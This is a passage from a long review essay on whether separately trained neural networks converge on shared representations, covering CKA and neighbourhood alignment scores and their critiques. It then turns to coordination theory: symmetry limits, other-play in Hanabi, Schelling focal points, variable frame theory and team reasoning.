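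When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million while still comparing ten neighbours, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collection, so size alone does not make the score collapse. Vision–language agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1 per cent of its size, which meant counting 150,000 items as neighbours in a collection of 15 million.

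This changes what Gröger and colleagues' result means. The neighbourhoods that still matched after their calibration were the nearest 1 per cent of a small collection. Matches at that scale can separate vehicles from animals but can't distinguish one car from another.

Shi and colleagues reply that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. They repeated the test on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The median vision–language score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score for small language models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, hardly changed. This clarifies Koepke and colleagues' finding more than it undermines it, because a larger collection is a finer test of similarity and only the near-identical language models pass it.

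Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions simply leave out the fine detail, using captions of different lengths for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Longer captions raised agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models then reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models when measured by calibrated CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by the rank correlation between the two networks' tables of distances, which gives more weight to fine ordering. The high CKA doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who tested whether CKA rises with capability and used much shorter captions.

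Language models from different families represented the relationships among captions within one category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This fine structure is therefore not noise, and each medium evidently has its own consistent arrangement. Koepke and colleagues describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as each kind of animal perceives it.

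They also relaxed the one-to-one pairing that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument depends on. In a dataset with about a dozen captions for each image, or a dozen images for each caption, agreement fell as they added alternatives. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker, because a picture's nearest neighbour may now be another picture with the same caption, which the score counts as a mismatch.

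*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) explains why coarse agreement might be the normal result. Doshi and colleagues built artificial languages in which every sentence starts from one abstract symbol, and rules repeatedly replace symbols with more specific ones until only words remain. Pairs of languages shared the upper rules but had different lower rules and no words in common, so a sentence and its translation had the same abstract structure but different words. Networks trained separately on two such languages represented translated sentences similarly, most of all in their middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. Doshi and colleagues also derived the best possible predictor mathematically, and it shows the same pattern. It has to recover the shared structure to predict well, while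 keeping the language-specific detail needed to produce the next word.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish shared neighbourhoods from shared coordinates. With shared coordinates, a rule for reading information out of the network in one language also works in the other. Neighbourhoods matched without special help, but coordinates matched only in networks trained on both languages at once, with enough sentences in the training data that mixed the two.

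### Whether newer models still follow the trend

Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models to check whether alignment with vision models still rises as language models improve. They fitted a line to the older models' results and used it to predict the newer models' alignment from their scores on science questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. On all four tests, alignment had levelled off, and the line predicted it less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend didn't return when they left out models with post-training, the extra stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It did partly continue on two other tests that are closer to plain text prediction.

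Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions affected the result. The original Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and vision alignment was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. Calibration did not change the second figure. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so it depended on how informative the text was about the picture rather than on its length. This fits the argument by Bangachev and colleagues that alignment must depend on the test inputs as well as the models.

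The recovery has limits. Alignment had no significant relation to skill at arithmetic problems, so it tracks world knowledge more than general capability. Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept. With the better captions, some vision–language pairs scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same medium. Neither study could include the strongest current models, because these methods require access to a network's internal activations and those models' weights are not public.

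Shi and colleagues found that the direction of a trend can depend on whether researchers clip unusually large activations before comparing networks, as Huh and colleagues do. In the middle layers of one family of language models, mKNN rose with size with clipping (rank correlation 0.84) and fell with size without it (−0.92). CKA reversed in the same way. This is only one family at one depth, but it is a problem for any claim about trends, because nobody would make this technical choice on theoretical grounds.

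### An attempt at a general theory

Shi and colleagues argue that the critics reach different conclusions because their tests differ in strength. The strongest test requires two networks to agree on every distance. A weaker one requires only the same ordering of all the distances. Two tests are weaker still, and neither implies the other. One compares each item's nearest neighbours, and the other compares spanning trees. Networks that pass a stronger test exactly must also pass the weaker ones, but not the reverse. For example, if one network's distances were the squares of the other's, every neighbourhood and spanning tree would match, yet CKA could be well below 1. Huh and colleagues' idealized argument predicts agreement on the strongest test, but their main evidence comes from one of the weakest.

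The theory also gives reason to doubt Gröger and colleagues' negative result. After shuffling, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers where activity spreads over the most independent directions, which may not be the layers where the networks really agree. If the chance level in those layers grows faster with model size than the best real score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a flat or falling one. The table shows the correlation between model size and best-layer CKA in four families of language models.

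| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that whether overall geometry converges remains an open question, which seems right. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The problem largely doesn't affect mKNN, because its chance level is the same in every layer.

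The other half of the theory concerns when separately trained networks will agree. One of its examples is a linear autoencoder, a simple network whose front half compresses an input and whose back half reconstructs it. If the front half stretches its representation in some direction, the back half can undo the stretch and the output is the same, so the data don't determine the amount of stretch. In ordinary training, the amount in each run came from its random starting values. None of 48 pairs of runs passed the tests of agreement on distances, CKA or neighbourhoods, however much data they had. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples.

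This is close to a coordination problem. Many solutions work equally well, and more evidence about the world doesn't help to choose among them. The runs converge because the people who set up the training included a rule for choosing.

The theory holds less well outside such simple models. It proves that, in an idealized setting, two contrastive learners with different training objectives will learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. But when Shi and colleagues trained real image networks on 500,000 pictures using the two objectives, all 64 pairs failed even the test for agreement on neighbourhoods.

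### From shared relations to one reality

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which would apply even if every alignment score were perfect. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share structure. Their evidence includes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to category names without any paired examples, using only the similarities among the images and among the names. The classifier was 51 per cent accurate on ten categories, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

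What Ramidi and Scharp reject is the step from shared structure to the structure of reality. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

- Networks share structure.
- The amount they share is growing.
- The shared structure is accurate.
- Its accuracy is growing.
- It captures the fundamental structure of reality.

Alignment scores bear directly on only the first two. Ramidi and Scharp's main counterexample to the last is the dragon. The English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart lies near *serpente* and *monstro*, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. The words and pictures share this structure even though dragons don't exist.

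A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a statistical model of the world also covers what people write and draw. That would preserve the idea of a shared model, but it would partly be a model of human culture.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A state might become active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". The correlations are the same either way. An alignment score compares only such patterns, so two networks could match perfectly and share the same errors. Something similar happened with the models of molecules and materials that became more alike on unfamiliar structures, where they lost information.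 Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with a state, because on several leading theories its use helps determine what it represents.

*Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that nothing in the mathematics of a kernel or a table of co-occurrences requires an ideal form behind the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it proposes instead that categories are useful groupings held together by human practice, and that the shared geometry reflects this changing practice at one point in time. If so, equally capable networks should agree less when trained on text from different centuries than when trained on text from the same century.

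These arguments count against the more ambitious reading of the Platonic hypothesis. Landau and Keren acknowledge that the arguments do not refute the modest reading, on which networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

### What survives the critiques

No critic disputes that capable vision and language models group the same broad kinds of things together far more often than chance. This finding holds after correction for width, depth and the choice of layers, and it doesn't depend on any view about the nature of reality. It is less certain that the agreement grows with capability, because the trend varies with the captions, the measure of capability and how the activations are prepared. Agreement on exact distances across the whole layout remains unproven.

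The critics' strongest evidence, however, comes from comparing vision models with language models, and two language models are much more alike. Even among millions of items, an item has many of the same close neighbours in both models, and both order the members of a single category in nearly the same way. So even if the critiques are right, separately trained language models share a good deal of structure, including fine detail. But they may have learned from much of the same text, so their similarity is weaker evidence that the world itself made them converge.

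## The case that shared structure cannot choose between equivalent conventions

Suppose the critics of convergence are wrong and two networks have exactly the same kernel. Each must pull one of ten identical levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. The symmetry argument implies that, however much they know about the world, they can do no better than choosing at random, which gives them a one-in-ten chance of matching. If swapping the options changes nothing that a player's choice depends on, neither player has a basis for favouring one of them.

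### Why interchangeable options limit agreement

Let p(x) be the probability that a player chooses option x. A player chooses by structure alone if renaming the options renames its choice and has no other effect. So if σ is a relabelling, the player picks σ(x) in the relabelled structure exactly as often as it picks x in the original. When σ is a symmetry, the two structures are the same, and therefore

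p(σ(x)) = p(x).

Now take n interchangeable options, meaning that for any two of them some symmetry carries one to the other. The player must choose all n equally often. If one player's total probability of choosing among them is a, and the other's is b, the two match on one of these options with probability

n × (a/n) × (b/n) = ab/n ≤ 1/n.

Options can have structure and still be interchangeable. At a round table with ten seats, every seat has two neighbours and a seat opposite. Rotating the table by one place preserves these relations, so two players who must pick the same seat still match only one time in ten. The earlier result that a player who ignores names chooses uniformly is the special case in which every reshuffling of the options is a symmetry.

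Real programs do not have to choose at random. A trained network might pull the fourth lever every time because its random starting weights or the order of the levers in its input broke the tie. Two such networks could always match or never match. But if each network's tie breaks at random and independently of the other's, the average match rate over many pairs is again 1/n. So when networks agree more often than this, something besides the structure must explain it, such as visible labels, a common order of presentation or shared training data.

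### Solutions that ignore names

Harsanyi and Selten addressed this problem in game theory in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They proposed criteria for selecting a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. One of their requirements was invariance, meaning that if two games differ only in their labels, their solutions may differ only in those labels.

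The game of heads or tails has three equilibria: both players say heads, both say tails, or both toss a fair coin. Swapping the names turns the heads equilibrium into the tails equilibrium, so a theory that selected either one would violate invariance. That leaves the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is the worst of the three because the players match only half the time, while in the other two they always match.

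Whether options are interchangeable also depends on how the players see them. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) treat the information in a frame (the way a game appears to its players) as a set of symmetries consistent with the payoffs. A frame can therefore remove symmetries that the payoffs allow. Painting one of ten levers red changes no payoff, but it distinguishes that lever from the other nine, so two players who both see the paint can coordinate by choosing it.

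Players can also break the symmetry by playing repeatedly. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination problem without a common language for the options. At each point, a player's strategy must respect the symmetries that remain. Each round can remove some of them, because "the lever we both pulled last time" is a description that both players understand. In some of the paper's examples, players use such precedents as focal points.

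Even a mismatch can help players coordinate in later rounds. Suppose there are three levers and each player can see what the other pulled. If they pull the same lever in the first round, they can return to it. If they pull different levers, both can choose the one that neither pulled. They therefore match in every round after the first, although their chance of matching in the first round was only one in three. With ten levers, a mismatch leaves eight untouched, but the players can narrow their choice to the two they pulled.

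In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) trained a program to adapt to its partner's habits in a two-round game with ten levers. They randomly relabelled the levers during training, so that a few training partners could stand in for partners with many different habits. The program then did better with partners it had never met. But relabelling could not help in the first round, because a new partner's first choice of lever is unpredictable.

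### The lever that pays less

Hu and colleagues used a small change to the lever game to illustrate how symmetry hinders coordination. If both players pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for nine of the ten levers and 0.9 for the other. The nine are interchangeable, so players who choose among them match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both players can pick it every time.

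If each player independently pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, their average reward is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

The expected payoff is 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between. The odd lever would remain the best choice even if its payoff were only 0.12, because it is unique and the players can't reliably coordinate on any of the levers with higher payoffs.

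Ordinary self-play never finds this solution, because two copies that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers. Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which pairs a player with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their average reward and φ is a symmetry drawn at random, training maximizes the average of

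J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

A strategy that depends on the fourth lever being special now fails, because the partner's fourth lever may be any of the nine. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned a reward of 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and across runs.

They also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour or rank. The best possible score is 25. Exchanging the colours throughout leaves the game unchanged, so a code such as "a hint about blue means discard your first card" is arbitrary in the same way as the choice of lever. These are the average scores:

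| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Removing colour-based conventions barely lowered scores in self-play and greatly improved play with strangers. The prediction task, in which the program learned to tell whether its own cards were playable, improved play with strangers about as much without using the symmetries. So avoiding arbitrary codes is only part of what makes strangers compatible. Twenty members of a board-game club scored 15.75 points with the program that used both additions and 9.15 with a leading self-play program.

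### Ties between equally good rules

Other-play assumes that independent designers can agree on a training method even though they share no labels. Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is then the best method the designers could all adopt. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that this isn't always true, because the original proof assumes that only one strategy is optimal under other-play, or that all the optimal strategies are compatible.

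The counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. A match pays 1 and a mismatch costs 1, and before the second round each player sees what the other pulled. Nobody can do better than guess in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If the players match, they can coordinate in the second round in two ways:

- **Repeat:** both pull the same lever again.
- **Switch:** both pull the other lever.

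If they fail to match, they guess again. Two players who share either policy average 0.5, since half the time they match in the first round and are then sure of another point. Relabelling the levers doesn't distinguish the policies, because "the one we just pulled" and "the other one" keep their meaning under any labels. But when a player who repeats meets a player who switches, every first-round match leads to a second-round mismatch, and the pair averages −0.5. If half of all training runs produce each policy, random pairs average 0, which is no better than ignoring the first round.

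Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play learned one policy in some runs and the other in others. They suggest that the same problem may explain part of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. This fits a result from Hu and colleagues, in which one other-play program treated a hint about any colour as an instruction to play the fifth card. That code is arbitrary, but it treats all colours alike, so relabelling the colours doesn't change it.

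A tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem. Treutlein and colleagues gave every designer the same randomly initialized neural network, which assigned a number to each candidate policy, and each designer kept the policy with the highest number. They prove that a suitable rule of this kind is optimal, and in their experiments it brought cross-play close to the best possible score. However, they consider this unsatisfactory because the shared network is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers have to distribute in advance. A general preference for simplicity could justify "repeat" over "switch" without such an arrangement, but only if the designers, or their networks, had the same idea of what is simple.

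Off-belief learning, which Hu and other researchers introduced in 2021, is meant to prevent private codes from forming. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as starting from a fixed reference policy and training a new policy on the assumption that all past moves came from the reference policy and all future moves will come from the new one. If the reference player moves at random, a hint that two cards are blue conveys only that they are blue, because a random player wouldn't have used it as a code. The method yields a unique policy for a given reference policy, so separate runs should arrive at compatible behaviour. However, the players give up codes that might have been useful. The method also cannot help them choose among ten identical levers if they pull just once, because there are no past moves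 to interpret.

Benintendi and colleagues built a game to show what remains after training has removed arbitrary conventions. Two players must privately pick the same one of five cards. During training, each sees the colours and positions in its own shuffled order. Players trained together with self-play always matched, but those from different runs matched only at the chance rate of one in five. Players trained with other-play stayed at chance even with their own training partners. Partners from different runs succeeded only when each could observe which card the other was attending to over seven preliminary steps, and training rewarded them for converging on the same card. They then matched 82 per cent of the time. Like a glance between people, the attention signal picks out a particular card for both players, which is information the symmetrical game lacks.

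### When items in a kernel can trade places

Alignment scores ignore rotations, but this does not show the same thing about neural networks, because a rotation changes only the coordinates. In the toy example of the cat, dog, car and truck, networks A and B differ by a quarter turn, and any rule that uses only the kernel works the same way in both.

A half turn instead moves the points onto each other, exchanging cat with car and dog with truck, which leaves every entry of the kernel unchanged. One reflection exchanges cat with dog and car with truck, and another exchanges cat with truck and dog with car. All four items are therefore interchangeable. Two networks that had to pick the same item from this kernel alone would match one time in four, even though their CKA is 1.

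The idealized world of lightning, thunder and birdsong has less symmetry. Exchanging lightning with thunder leaves the table of similarities unchanged, but exchanging birdsong with either one changes it. Birdsong is therefore like the lever that pays 0.9, and two networks that can choose any of the three events can always match by choosing it. If they have to choose between lightning and thunder, they match half the time. One network could even output "lightning" every time and the other "thunder", and every alignment score between them would still be perfect. Huh and colleagues' argument makes convergence exact in this setting, so more convergence could not fix the problem.

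In practice, two networks that read the word "lightning" also receive the same label, and the symmetry argument applies only to the extent that they cannot use that label.

### Structure that identifies its own parts

The best reply to the symmetry argument is that real structure is rarely so symmetrical. If the truck moves slightly, from (−1, −2) to (−1, −3), its similarity to itself rises to 10 while the other three items stay at 5, so the truck can be identified. The other items can then be told apart by their similarity to the truck, which is −5 for the cat, −7 for the dog and 5 for the car. This small change removes every symmetry, so somebody who received the new kernel without the names could work out which row belonged to which item.

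Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with real text. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector. Jha and colleagues collected vectors for a million passages from one model and for a million different passages from another. They had no pairs, meaning no passage that they knew to have a vector in both collections. Their translator learned to satisfy several conditions together:

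- A second network, trained to spot translations, cannot tell the translated vectors from genuine vectors of the target model.
- Translating a vector to the other model and back returns roughly the original.
- Passages keep their similarities to each other after translation.

The last condition matters because matching the collections as wholes can pair up the wrong items. For example, a translator from handwritten to printed digits might turn every 7 into another digit and still produce a realistic mixture of digits. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) attributes this failure to the lack of a uniquely determined translation. When Jha and colleagues dropped the condition on similarities for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero, although dropping either of two other parts of the method had the same effect.

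The researchers tested the translator by converting a passage's vector and finding the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors in the target model. For text models built on different base networks, the nearest vector belonged to the same passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time. This is much stronger evidence than an alignment score, because the translator was given no matching pairs of vectors from the two models. If thousands of passages had been interchangeable, the method could not have matched them so reliably.

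The method had limits, however. On medical records, which were unlike the encyclopedia-based training text, accuracy for such model pairs ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Accuracy for translation to or from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, ranged from zero to 72 per cent. Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80 per cent accuracy within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues blame the instability of their training method, and the successful runs show that the necessary structure existed. The method also needed a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 vectors from the source model and 81 per cent with 50,000.

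Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, proved when such a translation is unique. They considered two models of the same data and measured the distance between representations by how much the data change between them, since distances between raw vectors can vary from one model to another. Without paired examples, only these distances and the density of the data in each region are available. Together they determine the correct translation if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement that preserves all distances and densities.

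If data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, any rotation preserves their structure, so structure alone cannot determine how to translate between two representations. Concentrating some of the data around one point leaves only rotations about the axis through that point and reflections across planes containing that axis. A second, smaller concentration away from the axis leaves a single reflection, and a third, off the plane of that reflection, removes it too. Syrota and colleagues prove that datasets typically have no symmetries, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can remove them all and a sufficiently small change cannot then restore any.

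Matching is even easier if both models have encoded exactly the same items in an unknown order. A random scatter of points almost never has two equal distances, so the distances alone identify every point, even when the underlying data are perfectly symmetric. Two networks that face the same irregular set of options can therefore match them this way. If the networks have learned from separate samples and must agree on a kind of thing rather than a particular item, the symmetry of the underlying data matters again.

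### Near-symmetries and the choice of a rule

Exact symmetry may be rare, but near-symmetry can cause the same problem. Photographs of faces look almost equally natural when flipped left to right. Syrota and colleagues aligned image models trained on celebrity portraits and succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In each of the seven failures, the translation matched most faces with their own mirror images. This preserved the distances and nearly preserved the densities, so there was very little evidence of the error. The method could not reliably detect the small differences between left and right from several thousand samples.

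Partial convergence raises a related problem, because two networks can coordinate using only the structure they share. Suppose a vision model and a language model both group the same items as vehicles but arrange the vehicles in unrelated ways. The vehicles are then nearly interchangeable for coordination, even if each model represents every vehicle differently and has no internal symmetry. The critics found that vision and language models match mainly on broad categories, which limits how far the reply applies to such pairs. It applies further to pairs of language models, which also share fine detail within categories.

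The reply succeeds, though, for options that occupy distinct positions in a shared structure. The limit of 1/n no longer applies, and each option has a description that both networks can in principle use in place of a name. The reply fails for ten identical levers, because no knowledge of the world distinguishes one from another. It also fails for new signals that are interchangeable. Two networks may have the same detailed model of attacks by land and by sea, but if they have to communicate with two such signals, either assignment works equally well and their codes agree half the time.

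Even if shared structure lets two networks describe a word uniquely, they still have to choose the same description. Two networks with the same kernel over a thousand words could each find both the word most similar to all the others and the most isolated word. If one network picks the central word and the other picks the isolated word, they fail to match. Choosing between these rules is another coordination problem, much like choosing between "repeat" and "switch". The structure excludes some rules, such as "pick lightning" where lightning and thunder are interchangeable, but it usually leaves many others.

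Two networks with a good enough model of the world could agree on which side of the road is left and which is right. They could use asymmetries such as most people being right-handed, the heart usually sitting slightly to the left, and English being written from left to right. But these facts would not give them a reason to drive on one side rather than the other.

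## The case that shared salience can choose

The symmetry argument applies to players who cannot use the names of their options, but Schelling's respondents could use them. Schelling told the magazine Region Focus (2005) that he designed the New York meeting problem to find out whether people could coordinate without communication. Janssen (1998), in *Focal Points*, reports that people often coordinated in all nine of Schelling's coordination games.

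Schelling thought that a theory of rational play should recommend strategies at least as good as the ones people find without it, and should therefore keep any details of the game that would help both players. This is nearly the opposite of Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that a solution ignore labels. Under their theory, players in heads or tails can only choose at random, and Schelling's respondents did better than that. Both sides' mathematics is correct, but they disagree about whether the words "heads" and "tails" are part of the game.

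Names can help people coordinate even when there are infinitely many to choose from. When Schelling asked people to write down any positive whole number, their answers varied widely, but when they had to match a partner, two-fifths wrote 1. Two random respondents would therefore both write 1 about 16 per cent of the time. Schelling thought people chose 1 because too many numbers are favourites in some way (3 and 7, for instance), but only one is the smallest. In his view, finding most focal points takes both imagination, to spot a clue in the details, and logic, to see whether the clue leads to a single answer. People choose "heads" over "tails" mostly through imagination, since it has no logical advantage.

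### Three kinds of salience

*Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports the first controlled experiments of this kind and distinguishes three ways an option can be salient. An option has primary salience for you if it is the first to come to your mind, and secondary salience if you expect it to be the first to come to your partner's. It has Schelling salience if it is picked out by the rule most likely to make your choices match if you both follow it. For example, someone trying to write the same number as her partner uses primary salience if she writes 12 because she thought of it first, secondary salience if she writes 7 because she expects her partner to think of it first, and Schelling salience if she writes 1 because it is the smallest number.

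People trying to match a partner agreed at a rate of 0.80 when naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. People who answered with no partner to match agreed much less, so those trying to match weren't just writing down the first thing they thought of. But this comparison doesn't show whether they were predicting each other's first thoughts or looking for a rule.

Secondary salience can be very effective even when people's first thoughts rarely match. Suppose 30 per cent of people think of 7 first, and the rest think of so many different numbers that they almost never agree. Two people who write down their first thoughts will match about 9 per cent of the time. If everyone knows that 7 is the most common first thought and writes 7 for that reason, they will always match.

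To find out which rules people use, Mehta and her colleagues also ran ten "assignment games", in which each player had to assign a set of circles to one of two squares. They considered three rules, including assigning each circle to the nearest square and giving both squares the same number of circles. The rules predicted an answer in eight of the games, and that answer was the most common in seven of them. But people coordinated almost as well in the two games where the rules predicted nothing, evidently by using other clues. This result illustrates the researchers' own warning that "salience" can become a name for whatever people turn out to have chosen.

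### A theory of what players notice

The economist Michael Bacharach tried to make salience more predictable with variable frame theory, which he introduced in 1993. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) defines a player's frame as the kinds of attribute she uses to tell the options apart, such as colour or shape. The frame determines what she can choose, because she must be able to pick out an object in her mind before she can decide on it. If she sees a cube and three balls and pays no attention to their colours, she can choose the cube, but she can only take a ball at random. This is the logic of the symmetry argument, applied to what the player notices instead of to the payoffs.

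Janssen explains the theory with ten wooden blocks. Two are yellow and eight are red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, and the other nine blocks have a straight grain. Two players win a prize if they choose the same block. Both players notice the colours, but each notices the grain only with probability v.

A player who sees only the colours should choose yellow. If both players do this, they match half the time, compared with one time in eight for red and one in ten for choosing among all the blocks. Someone who also notices the grain can choose the only wavy block, but this works only if her partner has noticed the grain too, which happens with probability v. If everyone chooses yellow, she matches half the time. So under the theory, she should choose the wavy block when v is above 1/2 and a yellow block when it is below.

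The table shows what happens for three values of v if each player notices the grain independently. In the last column, players who notice the grain choose the wavy block and the others choose yellow.

| Probability of noticing the grain | Noticer's chance of a match with the wavy block | Noticer's chance if everyone chooses yellow | Average over all pairs if noticers choose the wavy block |
|---|---|---|---|
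| 30% | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 82% |

In the middle row, choosing the wavy block is better for those who notice it, but it lowers the average from 50 to 44 per cent. Players who saw only the colours do worse, because their partners often choose a block that they don't know is special. Noticing more can therefore make a group worse at coordinating unless enough players notice the same thing. Here the average improves only when v is above 2/3.

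The theory also explains why having a separate description for every option doesn't help much. Bacharach and Stahl imagine a row of bottles, each a different colour. One is hock-shaped (tall and slender), and the others are claret-shaped. A player who notices colour could choose "the green bottle" or "the blue bottle", but each colour is as good a candidate as the next, so a principle called symmetry disqualification rules out choosing by colour. Only one bottle has the hock shape, so both players should choose it. This reasoning settles the choice when only one attribute singles out a bottle, but if one bottle also had a unique label, the players would have to choose between the odd shape and the odd label.

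The main weakness of variable frame theory is that a suitable guess about v can explain almost any choice. When Bacharach and Bernasconi tested the theory in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (1997), they tried to measure separately what participants noticed, using the participants' written reports and earlier experiments with the same people. According to Janssen, the theory and these measurements together explained the results quite well, but Bacharach and Stahl considered the evidence for its assumptions about rationality mixed. They also cite the experiment as evidence of "noticer bias", a tendency for people who have noticed something to overestimate how many others have. In the blocks example, suppose the true value of v is 0.4 but noticers believe it is 0.6. They will choose the wavy block and match only 40 per cent of the time, when they could have matched half the time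 on yellow.

### Does salience give anyone a reason?

Variable frame theory assumes that once players see which combination of choices is best for both, they will make those choices. Gilbert questioned this assumption in *Rationality and Salience* (1989). She was criticizing an argument by the philosopher David Gauthier about two people who want to meet at a London railway station, either St Pancras or Marylebone. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there go to St Pancras, which makes it salient. Gauthier redescribed their choice as between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience, which means tossing a coin. They are sure to meet only if both seek the salient station, so he concluded that both should.

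Gilbert objected that Gauthier had left out a third option. A player who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of avoiding it. The chance of meeting is then as follows:

| | Seek | Ignore | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Ignore | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Avoid | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Two players who avoid the salient station always meet at Marylebone, so there are again two perfect solutions and no way to choose between them, as with the "repeat" and "switch" policies in the repeated lever game. This version of the objection depends on having only two options. If one of ten levers is red, players who avoid it still have nine to choose from, and match only one time in nine.

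Gilbert's more general objection applies to any number of options. If all you want is to match your partner, you have a reason to choose the red lever only if you expect your partner to choose it. Your partner is in the same position. If both of you are perfectly rational and know this about each other, each can go on asking what the other will do without ever finding a reason to expect red. Janssen points out that even a precedent doesn't help such players, because they consider only future payoffs, and any of the equilibria is consistent with their being rational.

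Lewis had already suggested a way around this in *Convention*. People may tend to choose the salient option when they have no better basis for choosing, and they may expect the same of each other. The tendency doesn't have to be rational. If you know that I lean toward red, even arbitrarily, you have an ordinary reason to choose red.

Bacharach and Stahl worked out how small the tendency can be. In their model, "level-0" players choose without thinking about their partners. Suppose there are ten bottles, one of them hock-shaped, and only a fifth of the level-0 players sort the bottles by shape. These players are as likely to take "the hock bottle" as "a claret bottle", so they take the hock bottle half the time. The other four-fifths choose among all ten at random. Overall, level-0 players choose the hock bottle with probability

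0.2 × ½ + 0.8 × ⅒ = 0.18,

and each claret bottle with probability 0.09. A "level-1" player assumes that her partner is at level 0. If she notices the shapes and realizes that some others sort by shape, her best choice is the hock bottle every time, apart from errors. Two such players always match, although they started from a tendency that affects fewer than one choice in five.

This doesn't refute Gilbert, since her argument was about perfectly rational players and level-0 players aren't rational. But it makes her objection much less important in practice. People have unthinking tendencies, and so do trained neural networks. To coordinate, they need similar tendencies and reasonably accurate expectations about each other's tendencies.

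Sugden and others defended a different reply, team reasoning. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?" She looks for the rule that would be best for both players if both followed it. If exactly one rule is best, she follows it, and so will a partner who reasons the same way. Neither has to predict the other's unthinking tendencies. A critic can still ask why a rational individual should reason as a team member, and the method cannot select between two equally good rules. Unless something else distinguishes them, "say the word that comes first" and "say the word that comes second" are equally good rules for heads or tails. A shared tendency therefore explains the popularity of "heads" more easily than team reasoning does.

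### Testing the two replies on people

The two replies make different predictions when the option people like differs from the one a rule would pick out. If the options are three popular holiday islands and an industrial town, someone who can choose freely will probably name an island. Players who reason about each other's unthinking tendencies should name the most popular island. If they reason as a team, they may name the town, because it is the only option of its kind.

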